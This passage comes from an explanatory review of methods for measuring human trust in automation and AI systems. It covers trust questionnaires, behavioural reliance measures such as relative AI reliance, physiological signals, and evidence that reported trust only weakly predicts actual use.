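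Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. In the failure videos, the car appeared not to slow for a pedestrian, and the chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. Participants rated each system on the 12 items, with "AI" in place of "system".

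| | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (should be below 0.06) | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| CFI (should be at least 0.95) | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A two-factor model fitted clearly better than a one-factor model, although its RMSEA was still too high. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 across participants, which is weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues found across words. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average items 1 to 5 and items 6 to 12 separately and never to combine the two averages.

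The main objection is that the second factor may come from how the items are worded. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them differently from positive ones, which can make the negative items cluster together even if both kinds measure the same attitude. Razin and Feigh warn against relying on factors made up only of negative or only of positive items, and suggest reversing the order of the response options instead of using negative statements.

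Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that trust and distrust also correlated differently with emotions. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative emotions correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were just trust reversed, each type of emotion would correlate equally strongly with both. This evidence is not conclusive, because people who respond strongly to negative statements may respond just as strongly to a list of negative emotions. Reporting separate averages for trust and distrust is still safer, since readers can combine them later but cannot separate a single score.

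### Scales for defence systems, robots and AI

The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Four of its nine items concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds". The developers included understanding because people need to know when a system is likely to work before they can trust it appropriately. But respondents judge their own understanding, so someone who is confidently wrong about a system can score highly.

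Porter and Fealing tested TOAST with 294 people who sorted bullets from empty casings in an online game. An automated aid called Helper could sort items for them with either 90% or 60% accuracy. Participants completed TOAST before training and after each of two rounds. In the first round, they decided one item at a time whether to let Helper sort it. Trust fell among those with the 60% Helper and did not change significantly among those with the 90% Helper. In the second round, participants had to hand over four decisions at once or make all four themselves, and trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. Helper was as accurate as before, so something other than its performance caused this drop, perhaps the loss of control over each decision. The final scores did not correlate with how much participants relied on Helper.

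Schaefer's 2013 scale measures trust in robots. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, act consistently. These percentages are easier to compare with the robot's actual record than ratings out of seven are. Researchers cite the scale more than they use it. Razin and Feigh counted 121 citations, but the scale accounted for only 0.6% of the experiments in their sample.

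Newer scales are specific to AI. The Trust in AI Scale, which Choung and colleagues published in 2023, has 11 items based on the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues proposed for trust between people. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports a study that used the scale, with items such as "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable". Respondents apparently did not distinguish between the AI's benevolence (whether it means well) and its integrity (whether it keeps to its principles), as the two factors had a correlation of 0.97. The researchers therefore combined them into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust".

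Other scales cover a single use of automation. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, used generative AI to draft items about trust and distrust in health advice. Ten experts and 30 members of the public reviewed the items before 385 people tested them. A specific scale like this may detect doubts that a general one misses, but researchers cannot use it to compare a health chatbot with an autopilot.

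Some scales with similar names measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. Someone might consider a language model honest and competent but be unwilling to let it handle their divorce. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents PT-LLM-8, which measures how trustworthy people think language models are. The scale has a single factor and an alpha of 0.90.

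### One question after every trial

Answering 12 items takes time and interrupts the task, so researchers usually give a long scale only at the end of a session. By then, trust may have recovered from an early drop. To track trust during the session, many ask a single question after every trial, such as "How much do you trust the system?" Razin and Feigh found single questions in 12.6% of experiments and pairs of questions in another 12.0%. Most of the pairs followed Lee and Moray, who asked operators about their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own skill.

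Single ratings can show when trust changes, for example straight after a false alarm, which Porter and Fealing's three TOAST scores could not do. But answers to one question vary a lot between repetitions, and there are no other items to show whether a change is real or accidental. A single rating also doesn't show why trust changed. Ana might answer 4 because she was thinking of the letters and the references together, or 2 because the chatbot had just invented a source.

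Giving a long scale repeatedly also causes problems. In one of the Army experiments that Wright and colleagues combined, researchers gave the 12-item scale 22 times. Wright's team discarded 95 of that experiment's 308 responses, some of which came from staff standing in for absent participants. Across all six experiments, the team also removed responses that were incomplete, took less than six seconds or gave all 12 items the same rating. The last check works only because the scale includes statements about both trust and distrust.

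*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes a three-item version of the scale as a compromise. Respondents rate whether they are confident in the AI, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. In two experiments with 362 people in total, these items, like the full scale, distinguished good systems from bad ones. They also predicted people's intentions to use the systems about as well as the full scale did.

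However, respondents to the short version are nearly answering the same question three times, since its alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between the items. It also has no distrust items, so Ana would score 5.0, the same as her trust average, and her worries about invented references would not affect her score.

### How little testing most questionnaires have had

Razin and Feigh identified 62 different instruments for measuring trust in machines in research up to June 2021. They found no analysis of reliability or validity for 24% of them, and only Cronbach's alpha for another 24%. In a third of the experiments, the researchers wrote their own questions, often with some items borrowed from elsewhere. When two studies get different results, it is therefore hard to know whether the difference is in trust or only in how it was measured.

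Razin and Feigh nevertheless think the better instruments are converging. They compared 25 multi-factor scales and found that 76% included trust in a system's capability, under various names, and 60% included trust that it would support the user's goals. This agreement is some evidence that the factors are real, although scales also resemble one another because developers borrow items from one another.

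*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated scale by changing its wording. More than half of publications that use the 12-item scale do so, according to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite. Even replacing "system" with "AI" could matter, because people react differently to different names for the same technology.

The original wording may also be biased. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the 12-item scale is skewed towards positive ratings. Researchers could still compare two systems if the bias raised both scores equally, but it would be a problem if they used the score to decide whether people trusted a system too much.

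### The US Army's questionnaire for soldiers

In 2023 the Pentagon set up a centre to develop ways of measuring trust in AI, and an Army laboratory took on measuring soldiers' trust in autonomous weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. The team considered existing scales too general because developers had tested them mainly on civilians and on young military personnel with little operational experience. None captured what it means to trust a weapon in battle.

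The researchers consulted experts at the West Point military academy and wrote questions about situations where lives could be lost, such as avoiding friendly fire, giving covering fire and staying concealed. Soldiers could say whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" and explain why. The questionnaire combined ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false questions and short written answers.

The team collected data from 114 soldiers at six events:

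- 13 took part in a tabletop war game.
- 10 watched demonstrations of four drone systems.
- 26 used an armed drone and a four-legged robot in a virtual environment.
- 18 took part in mock battles with simulated munitions.
- 23 used a network of new sensors, weapons and vehicles in platoon exercises.
- 24 used armed drones or robots in live-fire tests, and the drone test ended when all three drones had broken.

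Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis on responses from the virtual environment, the mock battles and the platoon exercises. They expected the items to line up as a measure of trust, but found four factors that did not. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because it contained positive questions about trust but was negatively related to them. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust.

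They suggest that some questions were confusing or double-barrelled, meaning they asked about two things at once. The most popular scale has the same fault, since its third item covers suspicion of a system's "intent, action, or outputs". The small sample of 67 soldiers across three events may also have contributed. A common rule, one of the checks in George Mason University's database, requires ten people per item, so 67 would be enough for only six items. The soldiers also rated different devices in different settings, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between a drone and a robot.

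### How defenders of questionnaires reply

Supporters of questionnaires can answer that the method worked in the soldier survey. The factor analysis exposed the fault before anyone used the scores to judge a weapon, and the researchers plan to use the results to improve the next version.

They can also point out that the 12-item scale has done better in use than its development would suggest. In Scharowski's experiment, the chatbot that answered correctly had an average trust score of 4.57 and an average distrust score of 2.31, while the one that failed had 2.00 and 4.81. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports similar results from two studies in which a total of 540 people read descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car or a medical app. Those who read about a better-performing or fairer system gave it scores at least 1.5 standard deviations higher. The scores were related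 to people's general readiness to trust machines but mostly not to their readiness to trust other people, which suggests that the scale measures something specific to technology.

This evidence is stronger for large differences than for small ones. Almost anyone would trust a chatbot less after seeing it claim that 50 is more than 5,000, so the result doesn't show that the scale can distinguish a system that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 85%. Most participants in these studies also never used the system they rated.

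The remaining dispute is about what the scores predict. In the same two studies with 540 people, trust scores were the strongest predictor of intention to use the system. But participants stated that intention in the same questionnaire, minutes after rating their trust, and would lose nothing if the system failed. The researchers accept that people do not always act as they intend, and call for tests against actual behaviour.

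## Measuring trust by watching what people do

Accidents and wasted effort come from what people do with a machine, so it is useful to measure whether they use it when they should. The Tupolev commander's opinion of TCAS did harm only when he kept descending against its advice. Researchers who know the right answers can also count how often a user followed bad advice or rejected good advice, whereas a trust rating has no standard of correctness.

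Behaviour is also convenient to record. Kohn and colleagues point out that people have to accept, check or override a machine's output anyway, so researchers can log these actions without interrupting the task. Every decision adds a data point, and the method does not depend on how well people understand their own attitudes.

Supporters of questionnaires object that people may leave a task to a machine because they are busy or bored, whether or not they trust it. The cause matters to anyone who wants to predict or change the behaviour, even if the effect on safety is the same. A busy operator may start checking again when the workload falls, while a trusting one may not. Teaching operators about the system's faults would help only those who trust it. Kohn and colleagues therefore recommend pairing behavioural measures with a questionnaire.

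### Handing over, taking back and checking

Delegation means giving the machine a task that the person could have done. Kohn and colleagues regard it as a strong sign of trust, because the person gives up control. Participants in Porter and Fealing's game delegated whenever they let Helper sort an item.

Intervention is the opposite: taking back control. For example, some researchers have counted how often drivers take over from an automated parking system. Lee and Moray proposed that operators favour manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic, so a takeover suggests distrust strong enough to overcome that reluctance. But Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) note in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that Lee and Moray's operators left the automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Someone who has become better at the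 task may therefore take over more often without trusting the automation any less.

Researchers measure compliance by how often people act on alarms or accept recommendations. For periods when the system is silent, they measure how often people leave it alone, or what share of its failures they notice. They usually average the results over a block of trials, which discards information about timing. For example, four acceptances and one refusal give an acceptance rate of 0.8 whether the refusal came at the start or right after the machine made an error.

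Verification means checking the machine's output before accepting it, and researchers usually interpret more checking as less trust. How much people check also depends on how burdensome checking is. Some experimenters impose a 30-second penalty for checking so that participants have a reason not to check everything. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that checking can become the norm when operators have too little to do, in which case it may reflect boredom more than doubt.

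Response times are the hardest behavioural measure to interpret, because a delay can mean either trust or distrust. When a machine makes a recommendation, a quick decision suggests trust, while a slow one suggests that the person is weighing up the recommendation. Dixon's students, for example, hesitated over alarms that were often false. But when something happens that the automation should have handled, a slow reaction suggests too much trust, because the person was not ready to step in. The evidence for this second effect is mixed, and some researchers advise caution in using it.

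The joint score of a person and a machine is a poor measure of trust in most settings, because a skilled person can do well while ignoring the machine. It works only in tightly controlled experiments where the machine never makes mistakes, so people lose points only by not following it.

### An example with 100 decisions

Many studies of AI advice use tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. Suppose a person and a machine separately make the same 100 decisions of this kind. The person gets 70 right and the machine gets 80. They agree on 60 decisions, and 55 of those answers are right. They disagree on the other 40, where the machine is right 25 times and the person 15 times.

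The person now sees the machine's answers and may change their own. They keep all 60 shared answers. On the 40 disagreements, they follow the machine 30 times, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11. They keep their own answer in the other 10 and are right in 4. Their final score is 55 + 19 + 4 = 78.

The agreement fraction, here 90%, is the share of final answers that match the machine's. The switch fraction, here 30%, is the share of decisions where the person changed their answer after seeing the advice.

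Neither figure measures how well the person used the machine. Sixty of the 90 matching answers would have matched without any advice. Two other users could have the same agreement and switch fractions but very different scores. One could have followed the machine on all 25 disagreements where it was right and on only 5 where it was wrong, and scored 90. The other could have followed it on all 15 disagreements where it was wrong and on only 15 where it was right, and scored 70, no better than working alone.

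### Answering, seeing advice and answering again

To find out what the advice changed, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without it. They therefore ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again. The method comes from research on how people use advice from other people. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use it to define two ratios:

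relative AI reliance = (person wrong at first, machine right, person switches to the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right)

relative self-reliance = (person right at first, machine wrong, person keeps the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong)

In the example, relative AI reliance is 19/25, or 76%, and relative self-reliance is 4/15, or 27%.

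Both ratios leave out the 60 agreements. If the person and the machine give the same answer and the person keeps it, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases where the person abandons a shared answer, because they see this as more about collaboration than reliance.

The user had a relative AI reliance of 76%, but they also followed the machine in 11 of the 15 cases (73%) where it was wrong and they had been right. They were almost as willing to follow bad advice as good advice. Someone who always followed the machine would score 80, two points higher than this user, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%.

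Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with advice does better than either the person or the machine does alone. The user in the example does better than their own 70 but not better than the machine's 80, so their reliance is not appropriate by this definition.

A score of 100% on both ratios is rarely achievable. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people could learn to recognise, from random errors, which nobody can spot. If all the machine's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow either the person or the machine, whichever was more accurate. Low relative self-reliance may therefore result from undetectable errors rather than carelessness. To tell which, researchers need a rational benchmark, the score an ideal decision-maker would reach with the same information.

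Schemmer's team tested the ratios with 200 people, who each judged 16 hotel reviews. All saw the AI's answer after giving their own, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced that answer. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, which was not a significant difference. The two groups' average trust ratings were almost the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

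The evidence that highlights help is modest. The increase in relative AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05). The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, so they had some reason not to follow it. This choice of reviews also left few relevant cases per person. If participants were about equally accurate on all the reviews, each of a person's ratios was based on roughly four reviews.

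Other experiments show why researchers need both ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Researchers who reported only relative AI reliance would have concluded that the examples helped.

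A combined score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The researchers warn against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

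### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in their review of 22 studies that measured it through behaviour. The table applies each view to the 100 decisions.

| Person's first answer | Machine's answer | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 55 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
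| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 19 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 11 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

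Ten of the studies took the traditional view that people should end up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, whatever they thought at first. The user in the example followed 74 of the machine's 80 correct answers (93%) and rejected 4 of its 20 errors (20%). The 93% overstates how well the user judged the advice, because in 55 of the 74 cases the user already had the right answer.

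Another ten studies took Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view, which covers only the disagreements. The remaining two took the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023. It concerns how much the technology sways people and whether this helps or harms them.

The three views have such different definitions of "over-reliance" that a count means little unless the definition is given. The same user over-relied 16 times under the traditional view, 11 times under the appropriateness view and 30 times under the dominance view. The 30 include the 19 occasions when switching was right.

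Which view is best depends on the question. The appropriateness view suits research on whether people can tell good advice from bad, because it isolates the decisions that the advice could have changed. It is less suitable for judging safety, because its ratios leave out the five cases in which the supervisor already shared the machine's mistake. Those errors get through just as they do when the machine misleads the supervisor.

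Several features of the studies also limit what they show about ordinary use. In 20 of the 22, people answered before they saw the advice. This makes it possible to calculate the ratios, but in many workplaces the machine's output appears straight away. Answering first gives people a reason to think about the case and an answer to defend, so these studies may underestimate over-reliance. Twenty studies also used novices, and seven used simulated AI systems.

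### What eye movements, skin and brain signals can show

Physiological measures could provide a continuous record of trust during a task, even when there are few actions to observe. For example, an operator supervising a reliable system might do nothing for an hour.

Eye tracking is the most established of these measures. Researchers record how often and for how long someone looks at the part of the screen that shows the automation's work. People who trust a system less tend to look at it more, but someone who trusts it little may still look away because another task needs attention. Studies of the pattern of eye movements, rather than the amount of looking, have had inconsistent results.

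Skin conductance rises when people sweat, and electrodes on the fingers can detect small changes. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, skin conductance tends to be lower when people trust automation more, presumably because they are calmer and have less to think about. *Persona-PhysioSync AV* describes a study in which people travelled the same route with a human driver and an automated one. They reported more trust in the human driver, and their skin conductance was lower when the human drove.

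The electrodes, however, detect arousal, which is not the same as trust. Sweating increases with stress, excitement and mental effort, so an icy road may make passengers sweat even if they trust the automated car, and a passenger who distrusts it may stay calm when the road is empty. In the driving study, people may also have been less relaxed with the automated driver simply because it was unfamiliar.

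Heart measures have the same weakness. Heart rate rises with stress and workload, and the time between beats varies less under stress. One research team reasoned that people who trusted a self-driving car would have a smaller rise in heart rate during an accident, and successfully used heart rate as part of a combined measure of trust. Attempts to measure trust using the variation between beats have had limited success. Kohn and colleagues advise against relying mainly on heart or skin measures, and doubt that either will ever correlate more than moderately with trust.

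Brain signals come closer to the thinking behind trust. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while other methods track the oxygen that active brain areas use. EEG recordings have shown signs of surprise when people watch automation make a mistake. Surprise shows that someone expected the machine to be right, which is part of trust, but people can expect that without being willing to depend on the machine. Kohn and colleagues recommend brain measures mainly for research on how trust works, because these measures need specialist equipment and more validation.

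Combining signals may make each one less ambiguous. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people worked with a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. Each person completed four sessions, each with a different version of the system. The versions were right either 67% or 84% of the time and gave explanations in either terse or natural language. Participants wore heart, breathing, skin, brain and eye sensors and regularly rated their trust on a slider.

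The researchers combined these data with button clicks and background questionnaires to build a model that predicted the slider ratings. On trials held out of the fitting, the model had a Q² of 0.64, meaning that it predicted about 64% of the variation in reported trust. That is a strong result for trust that changes from moment to moment, but the researchers did not test the model on new people. With only 12 participants, it may have learnt patterns specific to how their bodies respond.

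The model also cannot show whether questionnaires or behaviour measure trust better, because its accuracy was judged against people's own ratings. If those ratings were wrong, the model learnt to reproduce the errors. Its practical use would be to estimate what an operator would report, without interrupting them to ask.

### Why language models are harder to study

The reliance ratios require a single piece of advice, a clear moment before the person receives it and a known right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain that people's use of language models often lacks all three. A conversation may run for many turns, and early replies can shape later questions, so there is no clear moment before the advice. A long answer may be partly right. A request for career advice or a poem may have no right answer.

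Reliance can be hard to score even in a simple choice. Suppose someone must choose between options A and B, and a chatbot recommends A but gives arguments for both. If the person finds its argument for A convincing but chooses B anyway, it is unclear whether they relied on the chatbot.

When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the way a person moves from their first estimate towards the machine's figure. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. For text, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest edit distance, the number of changes between the chatbot's draft and the final version, adjusted for length. They also suggest comparing the meaning of the two texts sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph.

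Edit distance measures how much people change the text, which can be a poor guide to how well they judged it. Ana, the fictional office worker whose chatbot makes up references, might paste in a whole page and correct only the false reference. Her edit distance would be tiny, although she caught the one error that mattered. A colleague who reworded every sentence but kept the false reference would seem to rely on the chatbot much less.

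Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome: people rely appropriately if they use the model and achieve what they wanted, and over-rely if they use it and do not. This would work for tasks with no correct answer, but it makes appropriate reliance partly a matter of luck. It would wrongly count someone as over-relying if they took sensible career advice and then lost the job in a recession.

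Another solution is to plant errors in the model's answers and see which ones survive in people's work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with 77 participants, who used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, and the researchers grouped similar sequences of actions. They measured over-reliance by how far the planted errors influenced the final answers.

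The participants who over-relied least on the chatbot read the task carefully at the start and often edited text after pasting it. Those who over-relied most tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information. A researcher who counted those questions as verification would have mistaken over-reliance for caution, because checking a claim requires a source other than the chatbot that made it.

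The patterns are correlations, and the design of the experiment probably encouraged some of the copying, because Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it necessary. The researchers want software to detect over-reliance while someone is working, and the patterns could still help with that. But a person who pastes quickly may be short of time rather than too trusting.

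## Whether people who report more trust use the machine more

If people often use machines for reasons other than trust, their scores on a trust questionnaire and their use of a system will be poor guides to each other.

### What each side predicts

Researchers who favour questionnaires expect trust to lead to use, so people who trust the automation more should leave more to it. In Lee and See's model, attitude shapes intention, which shapes behaviour. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, likewise place trust between a system's properties and the user's decision about what to hand over.

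Many researchers who record behaviour implicitly make a stronger prediction. When they treat use as a measure of trust, they write about the two "as if they have a correlation of 1", according to Patton (2023) in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Others who prefer behavioural measures expect workload and circumstances to drive use, so they think trust scores will predict it badly. A weak correlation would support this second group, but it would also undermine behaviour as a measure of trust.

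Depending on a machine could also lead people to trust it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that people come to trust the things they depend on because they want to trust them.

Comparing people with one another is a different test from comparing a better machine with a worse one. If engineers improve an alarm, all its users may trust it more and follow it more often, yet the most trusting user may still follow it no more often than the most sceptical one.

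### The correlation across people

Patton looked for published studies that had both asked people about their trust and recorded whether they used the automation or agreed with it. She found 25 correlations, with a mean of 0.15, which means that about 2% of the variation in use goes with trust (0.15 squared). If trust and use both follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people in the more trusting half would also be in the half that uses the machine more, compared with 50 by chance.

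The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight are negative. The highest came from an experiment with six people. The largest samples, of 360 people, gave 0.30 for automation that did less of the work and 0.09 for automation that did more, a gap that chance would rarely produce with so many participants. So the link is probably stronger in some settings than in others, and the average describes none of them well. The average may also be slightly too high, because one pair of researchers reported a significant correlation but omitted the figure for a nonsignificant one.

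*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the journal version of the review, also concludes that more trusting people do not necessarily use automation more. In experiments that changed the machine's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. That ratio is rough, since ratings and rates of use have different units, but it suggests that a developer who judged an upgrade by the rise in trust scores would overestimate the change in behaviour.

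Trust and use moved in the same direction in these experiments. In one that Patton cites, researchers changed only how reliable people thought the automation was, and trust and use both changed with perceived reliability. Several other studies found that trust statistically accounts for part of the effect of reliability on use. Supporters of questionnaires can reasonably take this as evidence that trust affects behaviour, even if differences in trust between individuals do not predict who will use the machine most.

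### Army aviators with four tasks at once

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested the link between reported trust and use on 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In a computer simulation, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, handled communications and monitored systems at once. They could switch on automation for any task themselves, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four five-minute trials, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

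The aviators answered six questions about their general trust in automation beforehand and completed the 12-item scale after every trial. The table shows which factors predicted their behaviour. A dash means the researchers reported no result.

| Behaviour | General trust | Trust after the trial | Type of task | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching automation on unprompted | No (p = 0.74) | No (p = 0.99) | Yes (p < 0.001) | – |
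| Accepting a prompt | No (p = 0.72) | No (p = 0.39) | No (p > 0.10) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Time with automation on | No (p > 0.48) | No (p > 0.48) | – | – |

Aviators' use of the automation varied widely by task. They switched it on in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources and 51 for tracking, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring. They accepted prompts more often when they rated their workload higher. Their questionnaire answers did agree with each other, as those who reported more general trust also gave higher ratings after the trials.

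Reliability did not significantly affect use either, which differs from what Patton and Wickens found. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators regarded both versions as good enough. The aviators may also have failed to notice the difference, because they had four tasks to manage and only five minutes per trial.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that researchers need to move beyond questionnaires, but their sample is too small to support this conclusion. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Detecting a correlation of 0.15 in four studies out of five would take roughly 350 people. Repeated trials help with trust ratings that change from trial to trial, but not with general trust, which the researchers measured once. The experiment is good evidence that trust did not dominate these aviators' choices, but it could not have ruled out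 an influence as weak as the average in Patton's review.

### Where people look

Trust seems more closely related to checking than to use. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which automation helped people monitor a system. Participants with more trust in the automation's performance looked at the monitoring task less often, but trust in its process or purpose had no such relationship.

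In Patton's review, the mean of four correlations between trust and monitoring was −0.14. One came from a study in which people had to click to see more information, which takes more effort than a glance. Without it, the mean was −0.31, about twice the size of the correlation between trust and use. The three remaining correlations come from two papers with 41 participants between them, so the finding that trust correlates more strongly with gaze than with use is promising but not established.

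Time spent with a system may explain part of the link between reported trust and use. In Sato, Chancey and Yamani's (2025) *Automation to Autonomy*, 75 people worked over three sessions with an aid that was 70% reliable. Their trust in its performance rose, and they looked at the task less. Growing trust could have reduced their checking, but practice may have produced both changes.

*Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) reports that more trusting drivers looked longer and more often at displays inside the car, particularly around a tablet. Looking more can therefore be a sign of more trust, depending on what people look at.

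In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the documents behind each verdict. People who reported more trust used the AI's explanations more, while those who reported less trust relied more on the documents. A trust score may therefore help predict how people will check a machine's output, even when it is a poor guide to how often they will accept it.

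### Trust ratings from an F-16 simulator

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), a paper for the I/ITSEC military training conference, gives the best support for questionnaires among recent military studies. In an F-16 simulator, 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. In each of four missions, they had to tell real targets from decoys among five radar contacts. The system gave each contact a confidence score, and a score above 80% amounted to a recommendation to attack. The scores were accurate in some missions and misleading in others.

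Scielzo and Lin had participants rate their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet during the mission and complete a version of Schaefer's questionnaire for robots afterwards. The questionnaire scores correlated at 0.41 with how accurately participants identified contacts and at 0.48 with how often they followed recommendations. The ratings during the mission had no significant correlation with either, although the paper's discussion describes both trust measures as related to performance.

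These correlations are much higher than Patton's average, but they mix missions in which the system was accurate with missions in which it was not. An accurate system makes people trust it more, follow it more and identify more contacts correctly. These effects would produce a positive correlation even if trusting and sceptical participants behaved the same within each mission. Ratings during the mission did depend strongly on accuracy, averaging 3.82 when the system was accurate throughout or at the start, and 2.37 otherwise.

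Participants also learned whether each decision had been right before they completed the questionnaire, so success may have raised their trust instead of resulting from it. The study shows that the questionnaire is sensitive to how well a system works. To show that it predicts performance, the researchers would have had to give it before the mission and compare people whose systems were equally accurate.

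### Reasons the correlation could be misleadingly low

Measurement error weakens any correlation. If trust and use each have a reliability between 0 and 1, meaning the consistency of the measurement, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of use measure)

If the trust measure had a reliability of 0.9 and the use measure 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.22. For the true correlation to be 0.6, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.25, making the measures nearly useless. Measurement noise can therefore explain some of the weak correlation, but probably not most of it.

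Correlations also shrink when people hardly differ on one of the measures. In the Army study, almost everyone handed over resource management, so there was little variation in use for trust to predict. The trust scores, however, varied considerably between aviators.

A more serious objection is that the questions are too broad. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a general impression of a system, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely on it. After each trial, the aviators gave one rating to automation that did four jobs, which cannot show why they delegated one job and kept another.

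Narrower questions seem to help a little. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people decided whether to approve an expert's view, talked to a chatbot and then decided again. Of the several kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance on it, with a modest standardised effect of 0.21. Researchers can also ask about behaviour instead of trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of generative AI. Respondents still have to describe their own behaviour accurately. In the Army study, how often aviators said they normally used automation did not predict how much they used it in the simulator.

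People's confidence in their own ability may also matter, as it did for Lee and Moray's operators. In Patton's first experiment, which simulated warehouse management, participants used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

Chancey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust can affect use only when people have a clear choice and take some risk by depending on the machine. The aviators had a choice, but an error in the simulator put nobody in danger. A heavy workload can also leave people little choice, but the evidence on its effect is inconsistent. Patton found one study in which trust and compliance were higher under a heavy load, one in which load changed neither trust nor reliance, and one in which people trusted the automation less but also looked at it less. In her own third experiment,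 people's perceived workload affected how much they used the automation.

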